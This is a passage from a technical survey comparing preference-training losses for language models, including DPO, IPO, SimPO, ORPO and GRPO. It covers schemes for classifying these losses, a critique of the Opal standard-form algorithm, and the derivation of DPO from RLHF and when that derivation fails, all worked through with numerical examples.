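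Suppose two-thirds of annotators prefer the first response in each pair in the example. The best margin under the logistic link is then $\log 2$, so SimPO leaves both margins unchanged, while ORPO's preference term reduces them. The losses therefore differ in their expected gradients and optimal policies, as well as on individual batches. They might still produce the same ranking, because both scores rise with $p$ and so put the responses of any given policy in the same order. The full ORPO loss also includes an SFT term, which no function of a margin can reproduce because it depends only on the preferred response.

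### Schemes that sort losses by their parts

Several published layouts each leave out some of the seven parts. Tang and colleagues define a family, $f(\beta\rho)$, that varies only the link, which must be convex with a negative slope at zero. Every member uses DPO's score, so the family excludes SimPO and ORPO. It also excludes losses with extra terms or with weights that vary between pairs.

In exchange, the narrow family lets us match a smooth link to the squared loss near a margin of zero by multiplying $\beta$ by $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$. For the logistic link this ratio is 1/2, so DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ initially behaves like IPO at $\beta = 0.05$. The rule doesn't cover the hinge loss, which has no curvature at zero.

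RainbowPO covers more. Zhao and colleagues studied more than ten DPO variants and sorted their differences into seven components:

- length normalisation
- the link
- a "home advantage", which is a constant subtracted from the margin
- the reference policy
- contextual scaling, a factor that varies from case to case
- rejection sampling, which changes the responses in the training pairs
- an added SFT loss

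They use the list to point out that ORPO already had the length normalisation that SimPO later became known for. Their argument replaces ORPO's margin with the length-normalised log-probability margin multiplied by $1/(1-p_l)$, where $p_l$ is the probability of the rejected response. This gives an upper bound on ORPO's preference term that is accurate when the two probabilities are close. For the pairs above, the margins become 0.990 and 1.260 instead of 1.253 and 2.398, and on the 0.9/0.45 pair the bound is nearly three times the actual loss. The bound explains why the methods are similar, but it can't prove they are equal.

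A table of components also can't do this, because most of its entries record only whether a component is present. WPO and MallowsPO, two variants with contextual scaling, have identical rows in the RainbowPO table, but their losses may still differ because the table omits the formula for the scaling factor.

The components also interact in training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and measured its win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions, with two judge models. Mixing a SimPO-style reference policy into DPO's own raised the average win rate by 0.04 points in plain DPO, but by 1.59 points once the loss had length normalisation. Rejection sampling raised the average by 0.09 points in plain DPO and lowered it by 0.93 points with length normalisation. They report uncertainties of about 0.7 to 1.5 points for individual win rates, so the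 smaller effects could be noise. Even so, adding up the gains from its components is an unreliable way to estimate the value of a combined loss.

The schemes define some losses differently. Tang et al. and Zhao et al. list SLiC with a reference policy, while Richardson et al. list it without one. In the worked DPO example, the difference of log-probabilities is 11 under the current policy alone and 5 after subtracting the reference. If the hinge loss becomes flat at 10, only the version with a reference still trains on this pair. A claim that a new loss "is SLiC" is therefore incomplete without a formula.

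### Losses as truth tables

Richardson and colleagues look for the logical statement behind a loss. They set aside the link, $\beta$, length normalisation and any added SFT term, and keep only the ratio inside the logarithm, which they call the core loss equation. DPO and IPO have the same core equation, so this scheme doesn't distinguish them, although their optimal policies differ.

The translation treats "the winner is a valid response" and "the loser is a valid response" as two statements, each true with the probability that the model gives to that response. There are four combinations of true and false, and the weight of each is a product of probabilities. Each loss is defined by which combinations count for the preference and which count against it. The table shows ORPO and CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization), whose core equation is DPO's without the reference policy. The weights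 are for the two pairs from the SimPO and ORPO example.

| Winner valid | Loser valid | Weight at 0.6/0.3 | Weight at 0.9/0.45 | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.18 | 0.405 | Both | Neither |
| Yes | No | 0.42 | 0.495 | For | For |
| No | Yes | 0.12 | 0.045 | Against | Against |
| No | No | 0.28 | 0.055 | Neither | Neither |

The margin is the logarithm of the total weight "for" divided by the total weight "against". At 0.6/0.3, it is $\log(0.60/0.30) = 0.693$ for CPO and $\log(0.42/0.12) = 1.253$ for ORPO. At 0.9/0.45, the margins are 0.693 and 2.398. CPO's core equation is the same as SimPO's when $\gamma = 0$, so the table also explains the earlier counterexample. CPO adds the weight of the case where both responses are valid to both the numerator and the denominator, while ORPO leaves it out. That weight is more than twice as large at 0.9/0.45 as at 0.6/0.3.

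A single logical formula can't represent CPO's double entry, because it puts each row on either the true side or the false side. Richardson and colleagues prove that, under their translation rules, ordinary formulas can't express every loss on their list. They therefore add two constraints to the main formula, one for rows that the loss ignores and one for rows that it counts on both sides.

With $n$ different model predictions, the table has $2^n$ rows, and each row has four possible entries, so there are $4^{2^n}$ ways to fill in a column. Two predictions give 256. DPO uses four, because the reference policy also assigns a probability to each response, and $4^{16}$ is about 4.3 billion. Richardson and colleagues give this number as an upper bound on the DPO variants their system can define. It is a poor guide to how many useful losses remain undiscovered. For instance, it includes the losses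 made by exchanging "for" and "against" in any column, which train the model to prefer the rejected response. But each column also stands for a whole family of losses, since the link and $\beta$ are still free.

The scheme is more convincing as a way to find losses closely related to known ones. Subtracting the reference policy's log-ratio from CPO's core equation gives DPO. Doing the same to ORPO gives a loss that Richardson and colleagues describe as new.

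### Opal's standard form

Opal, the algorithm in the February 2026 version of Gaikwad's paper, takes a preference loss and outputs either a standard form or a witness that no standard form exists. If two losses have the same standard form, they are provably equivalent.

Gaikwad calls the three operations that build a loss *Add*, *Reweight* and *Link*. The worked DPO example starts from a margin of 11 between the policy's log-probabilities for two responses. *Add* subtracts $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for each response, which reduces the margin to 5. *Reweight* multiplies the margin by $\beta = 0.1$ to give 0.5, and *Link* applies the logistic loss to give 0.474.

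A loss is reducible, in Gaikwad's terminology, if it meets three conditions:

1. The margin is a difference of scores, $\Delta(a,b) = \phi(a) - \phi(b)$.
2. The weight depends only on the prompt and is the same for every pair of responses to it.
3. The link is monotone, so that it always rises or always falls.

The paper calls the first condition transitivity, and there is a quick test for it. Take three responses and add the margins around a cycle:

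$$\Delta(a,b) + \Delta(b,c) + \Delta(c,a)$$

If the margins are differences of scores, they cancel around the cycle and sum to zero, so a nonzero sum means that no scores can produce them. Suppose a loss took its margins from a separate model that judges two responses jointly, and that this model reproduced the preference rates from the earlier three-response example (60% for $a$ over $b$, 95% for $b$ over $c$ and 60% for $a$ over $c$). As log-odds, the margins from $a$ to $b$ to $c$ and back to $a$ are 0.405, 2.944 and −0.405, which sum to 2.944. The preferences are still transitive, with $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$. The condition requires the margin of $a$ over $c$ to equal the sum of the other two margins, $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $c$, which is much stricter than requiring a consistent order.

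The result of the cycle test also depends on how we divide the loss into a margin and a link, as discussed above. If $\gamma$ counts as part of SimPO's margin, SimPO fails because the sum is $-3\gamma$. If $\gamma$ counts as part of the link, SimPO passes, as it does in Gaikwad's results.

To check the second condition, one compares the weights of two different pairs at the same prompt. "Weight" here means an explicit factor in the loss. The weight of a pair in DPO's gradient, $\beta\sigma(-\Delta)$, also varies from pair to pair, but it comes from the link. Zhao and colleagues write MallowsPO's scaling factor as $\phi(x)$, but their formula averages entropies along both the preferred and the rejected response, so the factor depends on the pair as well as the prompt. Two pairs at one prompt will normally have different factors, so MallowsPO fails the condition.

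If a loss passes all three tests, its operations can be merged. Two added terms become their sum, two weights become their product, and two links become one composite function. Additions and weights can also change places, because adding a term to a margin and then doubling the result is the same as doubling the margin and then adding twice the term. Gaikwad gives no such rule for moving a link past an addition, and in general there isn't one, so the links must come last for the method to work.

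The last step removes an arbitrary constant. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change any margin, so Opal subtracts the average over all responses. If there are only two responses, DPO's scores of 0.2 and −0.3 become 0.25 and −0.25, and so do scores of 10.2 and 9.7. Opal then computes a short code from the result and treats two losses with the same code as equivalent.

Gaikwad applied Opal to 33 methods from preference training and the older field of learning to rank. Opal reduced 25 of them to 14 different standard forms. Ten share DPO's form, including SPPO, although the worked example for SPPO starts from an already simplified margin rather than the full loss. The other 15 reducible methods have 13 forms between them, so there is little duplication outside DPO's class. Gaikwad says that a loss must break one of the three conditions to be substantively new, which is hard to reconcile with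 finding 14 different forms among losses that satisfy all three.

Of the remaining eight methods, GRPO, RLOO, KTO, WPO and BCO fail the condition on weights. The other three are outside the scope of the method because RTO works on individual tokens, and PPO-RLHF and ReMax are policy-gradient methods without explicit pairs.

### Group normalisation as a counterexample

The most detailed witness in the paper concerns Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This reinforcement-learning method samples a group of responses to each prompt, and the advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The difference between two advantages is therefore

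$$\hat{A}(a) - \hat{A}(b) = \frac{r_a - r_b}{\sigma_G}$$

where $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in group $G$. The mean cancels, but $\sigma_G$ still depends on the other responses.

Gaikwad uses four responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. In a group that contains only the first two, the standard deviation is 0.2 and their advantages differ by 0.4/0.2 = 2.0. In the group of four, the standard deviation is 0.438 and the same two advantages differ by 0.91. (The paper gives 0.89 because it rounds the standard deviation to 0.45.) Adding the other two responses cuts the difference by more than half, even though the first two rewards haven't changed.

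The example's weakness is that it uses a group of two, where unequal rewards always give advantages of +1 and −1. The difference would be 2.0 even for rewards of 1.0 and 0.99. Since a training run normally keeps its group size fixed, a comparison between two groups of four is more relevant. Replacing the reward of −0.2 with a second 0.3 lowers the standard deviation to 0.287 and raises the difference from 0.91 to 1.39. The effect therefore occurs even when group size is fixed, but it depends on dividing by the standard deviation. RLOO doesn't do this, so its advantage differences at a fixed group size are a constant multiple of reward differences, which casts doubt on Gaikwad's similar verdict on RLOO.

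The witness proves less than the paper's heading, "GRPO Is Provably Different", suggests. It shows that the training signal for two given responses depends on the rest of the group, so a loss that treats a pair the same way regardless of the other responses can't match GRPO's gradient on every batch. But the response with the higher reward has the higher advantage in every group, so the witness doesn't rule out an identical ranking, which is part of Gaikwad's definition of equivalence. The witness also doesn't settle the effect of averaging over many random groups, which requires working out GRPO's expected gradient. The comparison is also between different kinds of quantities, since DPO's margin is a difference of scores that changes as the policy learns, while GRPO's is a difference of gradient weights calculated from rewards.

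### Checking Opal against its own definitions

Some of the published verdicts conflict with Opal's stated conditions. IPO passes all three tests in the paper, but its link, $(\Delta - 1)^2$, falls until the margin reaches 1 and then rises, so margins of 0.5 and 1.5 both give a loss of 0.25. The link is therefore not monotone, and under the written rule IPO should fail and the number of reducible methods should be 24 at most. The hinge link causes a similar problem because it is flat above 1, while the proofs assume a strictly monotone function. It would make more sense to use Tang and colleagues' condition instead, a convex link with a negative slope at zero, which both losses satisfy.

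Opal also assigns SimPO and ORPO the same standard form. The pairs with probabilities of 0.6/0.3 and 0.9/0.45 show that this is wrong, because their SimPO margins are equal and their ORPO margins are not. The two losses still differ after centring. For the 0.6/0.3 pair, the centred scores are ±0.347 under SimPO and ±0.626 under ORPO, so the paper's own recipe should produce two different forms. Most likely, the formula given to the program for at least one of the methods was too coarse, for example because it omitted the $1-p$ in ORPO's odds. The match can't be explained by the fact that both losses rank responses in the same way, because DPO and IPO do too and the program separates them.

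Gaikwad claims that each reducible loss has a unique standard form, but the proof covers only the arbitrary constant in the scores, not their scale. In the worked DPO example, the log-ratios are 2 and −3. One could centre them to ±2.5 and use a weight of 0.1, or include $\beta$ in the scores, centre them to ±0.25 and use a weight of 1. Both versions meet every stated requirement and describe the same loss, but they have different scores and weights. An additional convention, such as moving every constant factor into the score, would make the form unique.

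Another step in the proof treats "the same ranking" and "the same centred scores" as interchangeable. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 rank three responses in the same order as scores of 2, 0 and −2, but the scores differ. Losses with the same standard form therefore have the same ranking, but the converse is false. The appendix's further claim that losses with the same form have gradients of the same sign fails on noisy labels, as the 70/30 example showed.

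Gaikwad also acknowledges that Opal compares objectives, not training runs, and recommends choosing between equivalent losses based on implementation and numerical stability. The paper suggests that extending the method to token-level losses and policy gradients will require different mathematical tools.

These problems make a matching code harder to trust than a witness. A matching code depends on the formula that somebody typed in and on a notion of equivalence that the paper doesn't apply consistently. If the program reports a match, the sensible next step is to derive one full loss from the other. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the GRPO witness without accepting the theory behind Opal, and can then decide which level of equivalence it rules out.

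## Deriving one objective from another by a change of variables

Deriving one loss from another takes only algebra when both formulas contain the same quantities. The derivation is harder when one objective contains a reward and the other contains only a policy, because the reward has no obvious counterpart in the second objective. We then need a rule that converts every reward into a policy and back. Rafailov and colleagues found such a rule for RLHF, and many later preference losses reuse their derivation.

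### From reward maximisation to the DPO loss

Take one prompt $x$ and a fixed reward $r$. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

over responses drawn from $\pi$ itself. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation, and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives the average of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

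This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values don't usually add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum fixes that. The sum is the partition function, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and the resulting distribution is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The original objective now equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy doesn't affect $Z(x)$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

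Suppose there are three possible responses and $\beta = 1$:

| Response | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | Reward $r$ | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r}$ | $\pi^*$ | $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.550 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.550 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z = 1.733$. The optimal policy scores $\log Z = 0.550$ on the RLHF objective, compared with 0.300 for the reference policy and 0.307 for a policy that always gives response 1.

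Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example, adding $\log Z = 0.550$ to the last column gives the rewards 1, 0 and −1. With a real language model, nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ exactly, because it is a sum over every possible text. But even without adding $\log Z$, the last column has the right differences, 1 between neighbouring responses and 2 between the best and the worst.

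The Bradley-Terry model needs only the differences. When we substitute the formula for the reward into it, $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}\right)$$

For responses 1 and 2, this gives $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, the same probability as the original rewards give. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of each observed choice produces the DPO loss.

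Rafailov and colleagues show that the same cancellation works when annotators rank several responses. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining response, and the factor $Z(x)^\beta$ appears in the numerator and denominator of each choice's probability. The cancellation would fail if annotators gave each response a numerical grade and the loss compared the reward with that grade. The missing 0.550 would then be an error whose size varied from prompt to prompt.

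### Rewards that lead to the same policy

Rewards of (1, 0, −1) and (11, 10, 9) lead to the same policy in the example, because the extra 10 multiplies every entry in the fourth column by the same number, which cancels when we divide by $Z$. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Rewards of (2, 0, −2) are not equivalent to these, because annotators would then prefer response 1 to response 2 in 88% of comparisons instead of 73%.

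In the reverse direction, their main theorem shows that if $\beta > 0$ and the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, each class contains exactly one reward function of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. In the example it is (0.450, −0.550, −1.550). So classes of rewards correspond one-to-one with policies that give every response a positive probability. The condition on the reference policy is necessary. If response 3 had a reference probability of zero, its optimal probability would be zero for any finite reward, and the policy would contain no information about that reward.

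In reinforcement learning, subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the reward acts as a baseline. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the policy gradient could have high variance without this baseline.

For any dataset of pairs, the DPO loss of a policy equals the ordinary reward-model loss of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Minimising one therefore minimises the other, if the policy and the reward model are unrestricted. Only the optimal policies are equal, however, and the algorithms behaved differently in the original experiments. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. At every KL divergence, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. Both algorithms had the same target, so the gap must come from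 how closely each approached it.

### Questions to ask of any such derivation

The DPO derivation depends on conditions that are easy to overlook when using the final formula. The table restates them as questions to ask about any claim that one objective is another in different variables.

| Question | Answer for DPO | How the derivation can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is the map invertible? | Yes, between classes of rewards and policies | Several classes of rewards lead to one policy |
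| On which set? | Finite rewards, positive reference probabilities, $\beta > 0$ | The data imply an infinite reward |
| What cancels? | $\beta \log Z(x)$, because both responses answer the same prompt | The loss uses a single reward, or compares responses to different prompts |
| Does the data distribution affect the optimum? | No, if the pairs connect all the responses | Some responses never occur, or the objective depends on how often each occurs |
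| Can the model express every policy that the map produces? | Assumed | The model uses the same parameters for different prompts |

The question about data has a different answer for IPO, although its derivation is almost the same. As *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, IPO starts from the RLHF objective with a different reward and then applies the same change of variables. The reward of a response is the probability that annotators prefer it to one drawn from a fixed policy $\mu$. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) therefore writes IPO's optimal policy as a function of the preferences, the reference policy and $\mu$.

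Suppose the same annotators compare the three responses above, and IPO's KL penalty has a weight of 0.1. If 90% of the responses drawn from $\mu$ are response 1 and the rest are divided equally between the other two, IPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of response 1 over response 2 by 9.7. If 90% are response 3 instead, it multiplies them by 4.8. With an unrestricted model, DPO's optimum would be the same in both cases. Changing how pairs are chosen therefore changes IPO's target, even if the formula and the annotators stay the same.

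### When the model can't express the optimal policy

Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimal policy for "a general non-parametric policy class", which can represent any policy. A language model cannot, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. A single parameter shared between two prompts is enough to break the equivalence between the two objectives.

Suppose two equally common prompts each have two possible responses, $a$ and $b$, and the model must use the same log-odds $\theta$ of $a$ over $b$ for both prompts. The reference policy is uniform, so $\theta$ starts at 0, and the KL penalty has coefficient $\beta = 1$. The reward of $a$ exceeds that of $b$ by 2 on one prompt and by 0 on the other. If $p = \sigma(\theta)$ is the probability of $a$, the average reward is $\frac{1}{2}(2p + 0p) = p$, plus a constant. The derivative of the KL penalty with respect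 to $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta$, so the derivative of the objective is $1 - \theta$, and the objective is maximized at $\theta = 1$.

DPO's margin is $\theta$ on both prompts. With these rewards, annotators choose $a$ in 88.1% of comparisons on one prompt and 50% on the other. With equal numbers of pairs from each prompt, the DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(\theta)$ equals the average of these rates, 69.0%, which gives $\theta = 0.80$. More data wouldn't change this result, because the calculation already uses the exact preference rates. RLHF averages the rewards and DPO averages the preference probabilities, which leads to different policies because the logistic function is curved.

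The DPO policy is only slightly worse here. It gives $a$ 69% of the time instead of 73% and achieves 97% of the possible improvement on the RLHF objective. But the value of $\theta$ that DPO gives also depends on how the pairs are divided between the two prompts. If 90% of them concern the prompt with a reward gap of 2, DPO gives $\theta = 1.68$, and if only 10% do, it gives 0.15. RLHF with an accurate reward model still gives 1.0, as long as the two prompts remain equally common during reinforcement learning.

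The example also shows that the derivation fails at the step that inverts the map from rewards to policies. Several classes of rewards now lead to one policy, so the map has no inverse. Reward gaps of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give $\theta = 1.0$ under RLHF, because only their average matters. But they imply different preferences, so DPO gives 0.80, 1.0 and 0.80. RLHF does better only because its reward model can represent two different gaps. If the reward model had to use one gap for both prompts, it would learn 0.80, and RLHF would produce DPO's policy.

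*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves a general version. A limited policy can express only some reward functions, and DPO finds the one among these whose preferences are closest to the true preferences, weighting each pair of responses by how many times it was compared. If the policy can express the true reward, DPO and RLHF agree. Otherwise, DPO's result depends on the weights and can be worse than no training.

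In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, one prompt has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The model can therefore make response 1 more likely only by making response 2, the best one, less likely. Most of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, and annotators usually prefer response 1. DPO raises $\theta$ to match those comparisons, so the probability of the best response falls. At $\beta = 10$, if all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, the average reward drops from 1.00 to 0.97, whereas RLHF would increase it to about 1.02. Gopalan and colleagues assume a very large imbalance in the data, but DPO moves $\theta$ in the wrong direction once comparisons of responses 1 and 3 are about 3.7 times as common as those of each other pair. With equal numbers of all three pairs, it moves $\theta$ in the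 right direction and ends close to the RLHF policy.

The same paper proposes a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the score of each training response. A penalty restricts the offsets to changes in reward that, near the reference policy, wouldn't alter the RLHF solution. So in the two-prompt example, an offset of $d$ to the margin on one prompt requires an offset of $-d$ on the other. The margins can then match both reward gaps, with $\theta + d = 2$ and $\theta - d = 0$, which gives $\theta = 1$, as in RLHF.

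Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO approaches the RLHF solution when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy near its reference. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The improvement is large, but the results table gives no error bars, and the experiment doesn't establish that limited capacity caused DPO's lower accuracy. AuxDPO's offsets for individual examples might also help by absorbing mistaken labels.

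Similarly, a derivation that is exact for an unrestricted optimum may not apply to the policy that a restricted training run produces. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* that restrictions during training are inevitable in practice and can obscure DPO's connection to RLHF.

### Responses missing from the data

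Even an unrestricted model can miss the RLHF optimum if the dataset leaves out some responses. If annotators in the earlier three-response example compare only responses 1 and 2, the DPO loss fixes the ratio of those two responses' probabilities at 4.53 but does not restrict the probability of response 3. The RLHF optimum, (0.784, 0.173, 0.042), has the lowest possible loss, but so does (0.082, 0.018, 0.900), which gives the worst response 90% of the time.

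In RLHF, the reward model has no information about response 3 either, and its estimate may be wrong. However, the KL penalty applies to every response the policy generates, which limits the effect of a moderate error. DPO has no separate penalty, and *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same point about IPO.

Theorists express the requirement as a concentrability coefficient, which measures how much more likely a response is under a policy than under the data distribution. According to Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, DPO's guarantees hold only if this coefficient is small for all policies, because training might end at any of them. They propose training several policies on separate parts of the data and combining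 them pessimistically, so that a response is favored only if the policies agree on it. When each response has its own separate probability, the guarantee then depends on how well the data cover a single policy.

But good coverage doesn't solve the capacity problem. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, every response has a reference probability of one third, so no policy can make any response more than three times as likely as the reference does. This satisfies a condition that earlier work proposed as necessary for DPO to reach the optimum, but DPO still lowers the probability of the best response.

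Another approach is to reweight the existing data to imitate pairs drawn from the current policy. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) multiply the loss on each pair by the product of the two responses' ratios $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A pair with log-ratios of 2 and −3, as in the worked DPO example, gets a weight of $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, while one with log-ratios of 2 and 2 gets a weight of about 55. Weights of this size make training unstable, so they need an upper limit.

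In a test with four possible responses, the gradients of the KL penalty and the unweighted squared term in the loss pointed in similar directions when $\beta$ was large. As $\beta$ became small, they diverged and sometimes pointed in opposing directions, but they stayed closely aligned when the squared term had importance weights. The theory assumes that every response the policy can give also has a chance of appearing in the data. Weighting cannot correct for a response that is missing from the actual dataset, such as response 3 above.

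The best reply to the coverage objection is empirical. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, trained Zephyr-7B with several values of $\beta$ and used 32 fresh samples per test prompt to estimate the KL divergence from the reference policy. Larger values of $\beta$ kept the policy closer to the reference, even though the loss never evaluates responses outside the dataset. They suggest that DPO does little to push probability toward responses very unlike those in the training pairs. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce the 90% policy above, although the loss itself doesn't rule it out.

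### Unanimous preferences

When every annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, no finite margin minimises the logistic loss, so the data lie outside the set on which the map is invertible. The paper that introduced IPO bases its main objection to DPO on this case. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises the objection by saying that without a learned reward model, DPO loses an important source of regularisation and may converge to a policy that always gives the same response.

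Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the only responses and the reference policy gives them equal probability. With a 99.9% preference for $a$, the reward gap is 6.9, and the optimal policy chooses $b$ 0.1% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 33% of the time at $\beta = 10$. With a 100% preference, the optimal policy never chooses $b$, whatever the value of $\beta$.

RLHF has the same problem. An unrestricted reward model fitted to the same data would also increase the reward gap without limit, so the change of variables has preserved a fault of the original objective. In practice the two methods may still differ, because a real reward model has limited capacity and developers stop its training early. Whole populations are also rarely unanimous. A single label per pair looks unanimous only because the dataset is small, and a model that generalises between similar pairs will be fitted to some conflicting labels.

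IPO's finite target for the margin removes this problem, but not the problem of missing responses.

### Replacing the KL divergence

The derivation also works with some other measures of distance from the reference policy. An f-divergence has the form

$$D_f = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, f(u), \qquad u = \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The choice $f(u) = u\log u$ gives the KL divergence in the RLHF objective. For a general $f$, setting the slope of the objective to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1, gives

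$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(u) + c(x)$$

for every response with a positive probability. The constant $c(x)$ plays the role of $\beta\log Z(x)$ and cancels from the margin in the same way. The new loss is therefore DPO with $f'$ in place of the logarithm. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, describe this family, f-DPO, in these terms.

Two conditions make the map invertible. The slope $f'$ must be strictly increasing, so that each value of $f'(u)$ corresponds to one $u$. The slope must also go to minus infinity as $u$ approaches zero, so that no finite reward gives a response zero probability. Both conditions hold for the forward KL divergence, which averages the log-ratio over the reference policy and has $f(u) = -\log u$ and $f'(u) = -1/u$. With the rewards and reference policy from the three-response example, the optimal policy is (0.746, 0.180, 0.075), so the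 worst response is nearly twice as likely as under the usual KL penalty. The values of $-1/u$ are −0.671, −1.671 and −2.671, and their differences again equal the reward differences.

With $f(u) = \frac{1}{2}(u-1)^2$, a form of the chi-squared divergence, the slope is $u - 1$, which is −1 at $u = 0$. In the example, the formula would give response 3 a negative probability. The true optimum is (0.8125, 0.1875, 0) and is the same for any third reward below −0.625, so we can't recover that reward from the policy. At $\beta = 2$ all three probabilities are positive, and the derivation works for these rewards. Adding the usual KL penalty to the chi-squared divergence makes it work for all finite rewards, because the slope then contains $\log u$.

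Total variation distance fails more severely, since its slope takes only two values away from $u = 1$. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), which introduced f-DPO, says the framework doesn't handle this divergence well. In that paper's experiments, the usual KL penalty generally gave the best alignment but reduced the variety of responses. The choice of divergence therefore affects results in practice. An f-DPO loss is equivalent to RLHF only when the RLHF objective uses the same divergence.

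Hu and colleagues criticise the whole family, including DPO and IPO. They prove, under mild assumptions, that any such loss that improves the policy on prompts where the reference is poor must also worsen it on prompts where the reference is already ideal. For example, suppose the ideal policy gives each response as often as annotators prefer it. If annotators prefer $a$ 73% of the time and the reference already gives it 73% of the time, DPO at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of $a$ by $e$ and raises its probability to 88%.

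They attribute such behaviour to the reparameterisation, which isn't convincing for DPO because the original RLHF objective already has the same optimum of 88% before any change of variables. Whether the behaviour is a fault depends on whether developers want the policy to match human preferences in proportion or to give the better response more often.

### One loss with several derivations

The derivation from RLHF is only one of several that lead to the DPO loss. Asadi and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a sum over only those responses that appear in the dataset. For these responses, setting the slope to zero gives

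$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta + c(x)$$

The last two terms cancel from the margin, and substituting the margin into the Bradley-Terry model gives exactly the DPO loss. But the optimal policy differs from RLHF's. If the dataset compares only responses 2 and 3 from the three-response example, response 1 has no penalty, and the optimum of the new problem is (0.949, 0.041, 0.010), compared with (0.784, 0.173, 0.042) for RLHF.

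Both policies have a DPO margin of 1 between responses 2 and 3, so they have the same, minimal loss. This kind of derivation proves that the solution of the starting problem minimises the loss, but a policy with minimal loss is guaranteed to solve the starting problem only if the data also cover all the responses. The same loss can therefore be derived from two starting problems with different solutions.

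The new problem may also explain why DPO tends to lower the probabilities of both training responses. Asadi and colleagues prove that, at the new problem's optimum, a response in the dataset has at most 37% of its reference probability if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. In the example, the probability of response 2 falls from 0.3 to 0.041, although annotators prefer it to response 3. But the DPO loss is equally compatible with both optima, so the theorem describes only one possible outcome. Whether training reaches it depends on the model and the optimiser.

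*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an objective that starts from preference probabilities instead of rewards. The policy is trained to maximise the average of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ minus the usual KL penalty, where $q$ is the probability that annotators prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ is the difference between the rewards of the two responses. Averaging over the fixed policy's responses leaves the reward of the policy's response minus a constant. This is in the same equivalence class as the original reward, so the optimal policy is the same as DPO's.

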